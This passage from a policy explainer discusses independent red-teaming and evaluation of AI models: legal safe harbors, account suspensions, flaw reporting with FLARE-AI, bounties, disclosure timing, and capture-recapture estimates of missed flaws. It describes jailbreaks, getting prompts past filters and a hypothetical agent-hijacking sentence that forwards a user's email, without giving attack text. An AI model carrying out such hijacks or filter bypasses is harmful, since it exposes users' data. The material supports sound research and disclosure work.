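while for the dialect problem it is only

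1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%

The real teams are less independent than this. Apollo and METR have both worked with OpenAI before, and the four pilots all concern alignment and safeguards. People with similar training who ask similar questions tend to miss similar problems. Accenture may be a partial exception because it knows how businesses use AI, but that depends on what Anthropic asks it to examine.

People outside the companies have found incidents that the developer had not disclosed, even involving the dangers these evaluators specialize in. Koch and two coauthors write that OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that outside investigators uncovered at least one further incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Those investigators did not need to work inside OpenAI, because the agents had left traces on other people's websites.

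The two kinds of access could work together. The dialect researcher could use an ordinary account to show that the gap exists, then ask an embedded evaluator to run the same 400 pairs of messages on earlier checkpoints and look for the problem in the company's internal test reports. The researcher would not need to see the checkpoints, but the developer would have to let embedded evaluators take questions from outside and publish the answers.

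## Protecting researchers from account suspension and legal action

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements that permit their tests, but the dialect researcher has only an ordinary account under the standard terms of service. Those terms include a usage policy listing what customers may not ask the model to do. Anyone who wants to know whether a model will write hateful jokes about a minority has to ask it for some, which breaks the policy.

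### What an uninvited researcher risks

Account suspension is the best-documented penalty. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the affected researchers, so readers can't check these cases or tell how many there were.

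The exception is the artist Reid Southen, who found with Gary Marcus that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is one party's account of the dispute.

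A suspension can also halt a researcher's other projects if they use the same account. Longpre and colleagues wrote that some researchers therefore choose milder topics, such as offensive text instead of offensive images. Their evidence is informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who gave up before starting, so nobody knows how many studies the fear of suspension has prevented. They also cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk would sue them.

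An AI developer could also sue, because breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract. It might add claims under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards has violated both.

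Neither argument is certain to succeed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to see information on a computer don't exceed their authorized access by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling would help a researcher who only typed prompts into a valid account, but the Court did not consider AI models. Defending against even a weak lawsuit is also expensive.

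Both laws also carry criminal penalties. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the 1986 law. However, disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out that the policy expressly gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

Longpre and colleagues describe threats and an accusation, but no case of a developer suing someone for testing its model. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright case. A university lawyer who read either statement might well advise against a study, even if a lawsuit was unlikely.

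### What seven companies offered in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers who follow stated rules.

| Company and system | Safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons for penalties | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
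| Google, Gemini | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | Partial | Partial |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, v6 | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere, Command | Partial | No | No | No |

The ratings involve some judgment, and the paper describes Google as having a safe harbor in its text but not in its table. But no company received full marks for its safe harbor. Most of the protection covered research on conventional security problems, such as ways to break into someone's account, but not attempts to get a model to produce hate speech or misinformation.

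Anthropic and Meta also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A company with that power could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. OpenAI went further than the others by adding "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after it read a draft of the paper, although the exact scope was unclear.

### The two safe harbors in the 2024 proposal

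Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue or threaten to sue anyone who does good-faith research within the company's published rules. The company would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive its terms of service as far as the research required. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the work was done in good faith. The company could not decide alone what counts as good faith.

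A company can waive only its own legal claims. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain content, whatever the purpose, especially some kinds of images. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors against prosecution.

A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers and would reinstate any it had penalized by mistake. It would also promise not to use possible harm to its own interests as a reason to limit research.

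A company could protect researchers by letting universities or nonprofits approve them beforehand. Each partner would give out access through its own API keys, which the company could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. But a company could choose very few partners or leave out the organizations most critical of it.

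The other way to protect researchers is to let them appeal a suspension, preferably to an independent reviewer. The company would publish its criteria, reply by a deadline and give reasons. Unlike advance approval, this would help researchers with no connection to a partner institution, though only after their work had been interrupted.

In return for protection, researchers would have to test only the systems that the rules cover, and they could not disrupt a service, harm its users or deliberately look at other people's data. If a test exposed such data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

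### A suspension in the middle of a bias study

Suppose the dialect researcher now wants to test whether the chatbot is more willing to insult people who speak the dialect. The researcher plans to send 400 pairs of requests for a cruel joke, each pair with one request about a dialect speaker and one about someone who speaks the standard language. After 200 pairs, the model has written jokes for 20 of the requests about dialect speakers (10%) and 10 of the requests about standard-language speakers (5%). Then an automated system detects hundreds of requests for abuse and closes the account.

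With only 200 pairs, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 10 percentage points, so the researcher can't confidently say there is a gap. If the other 200 pairs had given the same results, the range would have narrowed to about 1 to 9 points.

Without any protection, the study probably ends when the company suspends the researcher's account. The company gives no reason and hears no appeal. Opening another account would break the terms again. Publishing the unfinished study would draw attention to the first breach, and the results would be inconclusive.

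A legal safe harbor would let the researcher publish those 200 pairs without fear of a lawsuit from the company, but the account would stay closed and the result inconclusive.

With a technical safe harbor but no legal one, the researcher could send the study plan to an independent reviewer, recover the account and finish the remaining pairs. The appeal would need to be quick, because if it took two months and the company updated the model in the meantime, the two halves of the study would describe different models. But the finished paper would still document 800 breaches of the terms of service in detail, which might worry the university's lawyers.

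With both protections, the researcher could finish the study, report the result to the company and publish it after the agreed delay. If a university had approved the plan beforehand, the company might never have closed the account. The company's filters could still block many of the requests, since neither safe harbor requires a company to turn them off.

### The request for a copyright exemption

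Every three years, the U.S. Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In the cycle that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including HackerOne (a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws) and a group of academics, wanted it to also cover research into other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section stressed the value of such research in a letter. The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the exemption might apply to any player containing AI.

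The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended against the exemption, although the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. Her main reason was that section 1201 was not the obstacle the researchers faced. The developer controls the computers on which the model runs, so it can close an account for breaking the terms whether or not section 1201 applies. Perlmutter cited the safe-harbor paper's own statement that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

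Perlmutter also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything in the legal sense. Section 1201 applies to measures that control access to a copyrighted work. A researcher who gets a prompt past a filter by adding strange text gets a different answer, but it isn't clear that this provides access to any copyrighted program.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Office denied the exemption, but its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the denial was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

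The refusal was partly good news for researchers, who don't need an exemption from section 1201 if their methods don't violate it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the decision for this reason in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. But Perlmutter relied on the evidence submitted in that proceeding, and a court could reach a different conclusion. Developers can also still sue for breach of contract or under the 1986 law.

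Perlmutter suggested that Congress might act and invited researchers to return in the next cycle if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. That cycle is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes on October 28, 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, and the last comments are due on March 22, 2027. The Office's overview doesn't list the subjects of all ten classes, so it is unclear whether any covers AI research. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the protection for security research will probably continue until October 2030.

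### New protections in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard framework that organizations can use to authorize and legally protect good-faith testing of their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that it covers researchers who study AI safety and unintended behavior as well as those who look for conventional security flaws. It therefore fills much of the gap that the 2024 proposal identified, but it protects researchers only if the company that runs the model adopts it.

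Other companies' statements remain narrower. IBM's safe harbor, published in February 2025, protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability" (IBM, 2025). The cruel jokes would probably fall outside that definition. On its security page, OpenAI invites outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws".

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to the 2024 proposal. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give free access to after a model's release. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business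 days.

This promise offers both legal and technical protection, but only to those evaluators. The dialect researcher, who uses an ordinary account, could not rely on it.

American legislators have so far done little to protect outside researchers. In August 2026, disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for people who report security flaws, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates a new offense for researchers or offers them a safe harbor. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act had no provision on security research when its sponsors introduced it in July, though they have since revised the bill. Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends safe harbors for outside safety researchers, but companies don't have to follow it.

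The state laws might make testing harder. Most of them require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks that include cyberattacks. disclose.io infers that this will give companies another reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking, since they often can't tell a legitimate tester from an attacker. Companies were already refusing such requests before the laws existed. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access, so a test that the system's owner has approved doesn't count.

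### People with bad intentions

Developers worry that someone planning a fraud will claim to be a researcher. For the legal safe harbor, security researchers have a good answer, which is that protection depends on what a person does, not on who they claim to be. A company or court can examine the conduct afterwards. Someone who sold a way around the safeguards instead of reporting it would have broken the rules and could not use the safe harbor as a defense. HackerOne gives extortion as an example of research that is not in good faith. A draft law in Latvia would also make protection depend on outcomes instead of intent, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), though the law concerns conventional security research.

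Strict terms of service also deter honest people more than dishonest ones. A fraudster can open an account under a false name and never publish anything, while a researcher has to publish under their own name. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore avoid studying weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

These replies work less well for the technical safe harbor, because the company has to decide whether to suspend an account while someone is using it. Keeping the filters on helps, but a persistent attacker may still get past them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who loses the account after 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance rises to more than 99%.

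The potential damage depends on the subject. A few extra cruel jokes do little harm, but one set of working instructions for a dangerous virus could do a great deal. A company could reasonably rely on appeals for most bias research and require advance approval for biology research, preferably from an outside body so that the company could not use the danger as an excuse to exclude its critics.

### Where the comparison with software security fails

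Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. Adding AI models to existing security policies would not close that gap. A researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives worse advice to speakers of some dialects has not broken into anything, and the worse advice gives nobody access to a computer or its data. A policy that covers only "vulnerabilities" could therefore leave the study unprotected.

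Bias research also looks more like abuse than security testing does. A security tester can often prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it once, and then has to stop. A bias researcher who asks a model for cruel jokes needs hundreds of prohibited requests to show a difference of a few percentage points, and has to produce some of the harmful content to count it.

Security researchers can often buy a device and test it at home, where the manufacturer can't interrupt them, but someone who studies a closed model has to use the developer's computers. That is one reason so much independent testing has focused on models with published weights, as Longpre and colleagues found.

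Disputes about good faith are also harder to settle in AI research than in security research. HackerOne advises companies and researchers in such disputes to look to common practice in security research, which has had decades to develop. AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had no such shared expectations. The researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to include the prompts that had worked.

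The usual 90 days of confidentiality are meant to stop attackers from exploiting a security hole before the company repairs it. But the chatbot's bad medical advice can hurt people without an attacker, and patients who knew about it could see a doctor instead. At the invented rate of 4,000 additional failures a month, the chatbot would fail dialect speakers about 12,000 more times during those 90 days.

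## Searching for unforeseen harms and reporting them

A researcher who has an account and some legal protection still has to decide which prompts to try. Working through a list of known risks is quick, but the list won't include harms that nobody has thought of. There does not seem to be a standard procedure for finding such harms, but the cases in the earlier sections suggest one.

1. Choose a setting and learn how the people in it work.
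2. Try the model on their tasks without a fixed plan.
3. Turn a surprising output into a claim that a test could disprove.
4. Measure how often the problem occurs, with a comparison group.
5. Repeat the test on other models.
6. Record the version, settings and date of every run from the beginning.

Each step can go wrong, as an invented example from a care home shows.

### From a setting to a claim

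The night staff at a care home write notes on each resident, and a chatbot turns the notes into a summary for the day staff. A researcher spends two nights there and learns the staff's shorthand, in which R means a resident refused a dose of medicine. The day staff usually read only the summary. If it says a resident took a heart tablet that she refused, nobody will offer it to her again.

A developer could easily predict that its model will sometimes summarize a note wrongly, but that gives the developer no reason to test whether the model reads "R" as "refused." A researcher who invented notes without having seen real ones would probably miss the problem too, because they would write "refused" in full.

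The researcher then writes 60 notes in the staff's style and reads every summary. One summary says that a Mrs. Hall "received" her tablet, although her note said R. A researcher who had planned to check only for rude or biased language would have accepted this summary.

One error in 60 notes is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 11. A screenshot looks equally alarming at either rate, which is a reason not to publish the example immediately. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. Mrs. Hall's summary is likewise useful as a reason to run a test.

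"The chatbot is bad at care notes" is too vague to test, because almost any mistake would seem to confirm it. A better claim is that the chatbot more often reports a refused dose as taken when the note uses "R" instead of "refused". Equal error rates for the two wordings would count against this claim.

The researcher needs new notes for the test, since the first 60 suggested the claim and can't also confirm it. Testing more claims also raises the chance that at least one false claim will look true. If the researcher tested 20 false claims at the usual 5% significance level, that chance would be 64%. The published study should therefore mention the claims that the tests didn't support.

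### Measuring how often it happens

The researcher writes 300 new notes about refused doses and makes two versions of each, one with R and one with "refused". Two care workers read the chatbot's summaries without knowing which version produced them. The chatbot wrongly records the dose as taken in 36 summaries of the notes with R (12%) and 3 summaries of the notes with "refused" (1%). The gap is 11 percentage points, and the true gap is probably between about 7 and 15.

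The abbreviation is the likely cause of the 12% error rate. Without the comparison group, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot gets notes about medicine wrong that often in general. A simple precaution is for care homes to write the word in full.

A model can summarize the same note differently on different runs. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) points out that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent this, and that an audit's findings depend on how many times the auditor repeats a query. If a model makes an error in 12% of its summaries of a note, someone who runs it ten times has a 72% chance of seeing at least one error. A researcher who reports the error but not the number of runs makes the problem look much worse than it is.

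The comparison can also be spoiled if the developer updates the model without telling users. If the researcher ran all the R notes in May and all the others in June, an update between them could explain the whole gap. Alternating the two versions of the notes avoids this. Rerunning a small fixed set every day may also reveal a change.

### Other models, and models that disappear

The researcher can repeat the test on other companies' chatbots to learn whether they share the flaw. But an error in the test can be mistaken for a flaw in the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is a self-audit of a study that had reported a failure across whole families of models. Five successful runs had already contradicted that claim, and the evidence could not show whether the models or the test program had failed. Models that reason at length before answering can exceed a test program's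 time limit.

The audit could not settle the matter by repeating the original runs because ten of the study's 15 models had become unavailable by August 17, 2026, less than ten weeks after the study's measurements ended.

Published research often depends on models that developers later withdraw. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers depended on at least one version that its developer had deprecated, usually a step toward withdrawing it, and 34.3% depended on at least one that its developer had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.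 The paper also cites a review of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. The reviewers could not fully reproduce any of them, partly because of retired models and changed versions.

In medicine, developers often retire models before, or soon after, the papers that used them are published. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,931 uses of common models in papers' abstracts. In about 42% of cases, the model had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for December 11, 2026.

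Losing a model does more damage to a study of harm than to most of these papers, which use models as tools and don't look for harms in them, because a study of harm makes a claim about a particular model. If a skeptic runs the 300 pairs of notes on the chatbot's successor and finds no gap, nobody can tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the original study was mistaken.

Researchers can't stop a developer from retiring a model, but they can record exactly which version they used. Of the mentions of closed models that Dong and colleagues found, only 14% gave an exact version. Wolfrath and colleagues compare a model's version to the lot number of a drug in a clinical trial. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the version, the platform, the cost, whether the developer plans to retire the model, and how others could repeat the work afterwards.

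In the care home study, the researcher could save all 600 summaries so that others can check the care workers' judgments even if they can't generate new summaries. The researcher could also run the same notes through a model with published weights, which would make at least part of the study repeatable.

### What goes into a flaw report

Finding a flaw does little good if the people who could fix it never hear about it or can't reproduce it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a flaw-reporting system with four main parts: a standard report, protection for researchers who follow the rules, bounties for more kinds of flaws, and a center that passes reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel summarize the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

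The standard report identifies the system, gives the times of the tests, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates and adds tags that help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, it should also state how often they occur. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, Longpre and colleagues created FLARE-AI, a free online form for these reports. They define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes flaws that are unintended or have not yet hurt anyone.

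A report on the care home flaw might look like this. The names and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ShiftNote website, running the model Larch 4, version of March 3, 2026 |
| Place and dates | United Kingdom, May 4 to 8, 2026 |
| Description | Summaries say that residents took doses they had refused |
| Expected behavior | Report the refusal, or ask what the abbreviation means |
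| Has it caused harm? | Unknown; no confirmed case |
| Could someone exploit it? | Unlikely |
| How to reproduce it | Paste an attached note into a new conversation with default settings and ask for a handover summary |
| Frequency | 36 errors in 300 notes with "R", 3 in 300 with "refused"; one run per note |
| People affected | Care home residents, and staff who rely on the summaries |
| Severity | High for a resident who misses a vital medicine; number of homes unknown |
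| Other systems | Same error in two of four other chatbots (versions attached) |
| Publication plans | Warning to care homes on May 22, full results in August |

The developer can use the entry on frequency to check the result and later to test whether a fix has worked. The developer may also be able to fill in some unknowns, such as how many homes use the product.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) outlines the proposal's rules of engagement, which are much like the conditions for a safe harbor. For example, the care home researcher protects residents' privacy by inventing notes instead of copying their records. If the researcher found a dangerous error in a real summary during the visit, they would have to tell the staff at once, even if that disrupted the study.

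Sending evidence of a harm may be a crime in some cases. If a report involves sexual images of children, FLARE-AI does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but had no set fields for its version or for how the person accessed it (through a website, an API or another company's product), all of which developers said they need. Security researchers wanted short forms, but recipients wanted detailed ones. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

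### Flaws that many models share

If a flaw found in one chatbot also appears in others, their developers need the report too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who found the flaw has to contact each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to inform a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

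The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would receive one report and pass it to developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients could subscribe to tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a security agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". For sensitive flaws, the center would also decide how long to wait before telling the public.

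Parts of this system exist in 2026. FLARE-AI can produce a report that other organizations' software can read, but when it launched as a demonstration in July, it delivered reports to only a few organizations. One possible recipient is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center has long coordinated software repairs among competing companies. The university's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* says that recipients can address a flaw themselves or coordinate its repair among the affected companies. But no single organization appears to coordinate repairs yet for the full range of AI flaws, including bias and bad advice.

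A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but this also means it can't be used to detect when several people have reported the same flaw. No one has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the experts consulted worked for North American and European organizations, so the form may suit reporters elsewhere less well.

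### What bounties pay for

A bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Longpre and Appel want AI companies to extend bounties beyond security to safety and trustworthiness. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies with AI products up to August 2025. About 40% offered bounties, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Among the companies that provide models, only 8% had no public way to report one.

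Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it. But only 10 of the 22 that mentioned harmful or insecure outputs accepted reports of those. Three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) accepted reports of them, and 1 of the 7 that mentioned hallucinations (false statements by a model) did the same. Many companies would probably class the care home flaw as a hallucination and pay nothing for it.

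Companies' reasons for these exclusions are understandable, since a security team wants something definite to repair. Amazon says in its policy that such issues may have "no clear application security impact", Meta excludes some that people "cannot consistently" reproduce, and OpenAI mentions problems that it can't fix directly. But the objection about reproducibility is weaker than it looks, because anyone can run the 300 pairs again and see whether the rates are similar, even though nobody can predict which summary will be wrong.

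A 2024 pilot at DEF CON, a hacking conference, applied this idea. Longpre and colleagues describe how participants received a document that stated what the model was for and had to submit statistically valid evidence that the model fell short of that purpose. An independent panel settled disputes. The pilot shows that a bounty can cover more than security flaws, although organizing a panel for a conference is easier than running one all year.

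OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its security bounty, saying that they are not individual bugs it can fix directly. In the same rules, it acknowledged that "we can't predict every way people will use or misuse our technology". In March 2026, it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new program covers attacks that hijack an AI agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways around account restrictions. A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

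The program excludes jailbreaks and general violations of content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety. OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. The care home flaw might qualify, since one fix would be for the chatbot to ask about unclear abbreviations. A tendency to give worse advice in a dialect would be less likely to qualify, because nobody may know how to fix it. In both cases, the researcher would have to do the work before learning whether OpenAI would pay.

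OpenAI also pays for some jailbreaks in private programs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer five questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI (2026) later made the program permanent and raised the top reward to $50,000. The original terms put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable for instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon. But a bounty for getting a model to answer five set questions tests a danger that OpenAI already had in mind, so it is unlikely to reveal an unforeseen one.

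### When to publish

There is no common limit on how long a developer can ask a researcher to wait. OpenAI (2025) says in its security vulnerability policy that it aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and it asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix. The policy sets no maximum delay and doesn't cover model behavior. Piao and colleagues found that some companies promised a response within 90 days and others "as soon as possible".

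The limits described in the previous section, usually 90 days under the 2024 safe-harbor proposal and normally 30 business days under the EU Code, apply only under those arrangements. A researcher who has made no agreement can usually publish at once, but may lose the company's cooperation and the protection of its safe harbor. *Policy Pulse* reported that from September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would give companies a much shorter deadline, 24 hours, to send an early warning to the authorities, but not the public, when attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability.

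The usual argument for delay is that publication helps attackers. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes an AI agent forward its user's email, and the developer needs ten days to block it. If publication would lead to 500 attacks a day, waiting until the sentence is blocked might prevent 5,000 attacks. It would prevent fewer if attackers already know the sentence. Delay also gives the developer time to check the finding, since a false alarm could lead care homes to abandon a useful product.

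People who favor early publication argue that users can protect themselves only if they know about a flaw, and that developers can easily ignore a private report. Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that flaws now tend to be either emailed to a developer and forgotten or "blasted on social media", and that neither approach ensures they get fixed. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets recommend a "default to disclosure", though their employer sells services for handling such reports. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* also suggests that public criticism can speed up fixes.

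Deciding when to publish a flaw is harder when many models share it. If six developers each independently have an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, the chance that all six finish in time is only about 26%. A researcher who waits for the slowest developer may wait indefinitely, but publishing as soon as the fastest has finished exposes the other five developers' customers. A coordination center could set one publication date for everyone and consider requests for more time.

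Researchers can often publish a warning before the details. The care home researcher can tell homes within days to write "refused" in full, and that advice would give attackers almost no help. For the email attack, the researcher could withhold the sentence and still advise people to disconnect the agent from their inbox.

Researchers should save their evidence before they contact the developer, because a fix can make the flaw impossible to demonstrate. By the end of 2023, for example, Whisper no longer produced most of the invented sentences that Koenecke and colleagues had found. A researcher without the original transcripts would have had trouble proving that the problem had existed.

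### Estimating what nobody has found

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a search missed by comparing its results with those of a second, separate search. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

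Suppose that team A finds 40 flaws in a model, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Together they know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws. Team A found 12 of team B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If team A also found 40% of the flaws that team B missed, its 40 flaws are 40% of the total, so the model has 100 flaws.

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general argument. If there are N flaws and the teams find each one with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should find about Np₁ and Np₂ flaws and share about Np₁p₂. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the number shared leaves N:

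N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both teams found. The estimate implies that 42 flaws remain unfound.

With small numbers, a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman works better. It adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (41 × 31 / 13) − 1, or about 97. Even if every assumption holds, chance makes the estimate uncertain, with a rough 95% range of 65 to 129.

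The assumptions often fail. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions, 1,000 times each. They recommended Chapman's version over five alternatives, but its typical estimate never exceeded the true number of defects and was up to 93% too low. It did worst when the inspectors were likely to find few defects in common. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

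Teams with similar training make the estimate too low because they tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the model really has 100 flaws, of which 50 are easy for security specialists to notice and 50 are hard. Team A finds 35 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, and team B finds 25 and 5. Their totals are still 40 and 30. But they now share about 35 × 25 / 50 = 17.5 easy flaws and 5 × 5 / 50 = 0.5 hard ones, or 18 altogether. The estimate falls to

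40 × 30 / 18 ≈ 67

The teams know of 52 flaws and would conclude that about 15 remain, when the true number is 48.

Flaws that neither team could reach don't affect the estimate. Suppose the original estimate of 100 was right for English, but the model has another 80 flaws that appear only in Khmer, which nobody on either team reads. The teams still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, so they still estimate 100, although the model has 180. The same is true of flaws that appear only after fine-tuning, if both teams used a chat window. The method estimates how many flaws people with the teams' skills and access could find.

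The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a study that counted links between documents in two ways, by label and by name. Writers needed only a label or a name to cite something, so few links appeared on both lists, which inflated the estimate. If one team tested medical questions and another tested legal ones, they would also find few of the same harms, and the estimate would again be too high.

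It is also often unclear whether two reports describe the same AI flaw. One team may report that a model gives bad medical advice in a dialect, while the other reports that it misunderstands a dialect word for chest pain. If strict matching reduces the number of shared flaws from 12 to 8, the estimate rises to 150. If loose matching increases it to 20, the estimate falls to 60. Standard reports would make matching easier, but people would still have to judge many cases. Both teams also have to search the same version of the model and keep complete lists, including minor flaws that they would not normally publish.

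Researchers have begun to try the method on AI systems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete records of AI agents' actions, using artificial data. The paper also cites a project that applies the method to security audits by language models.

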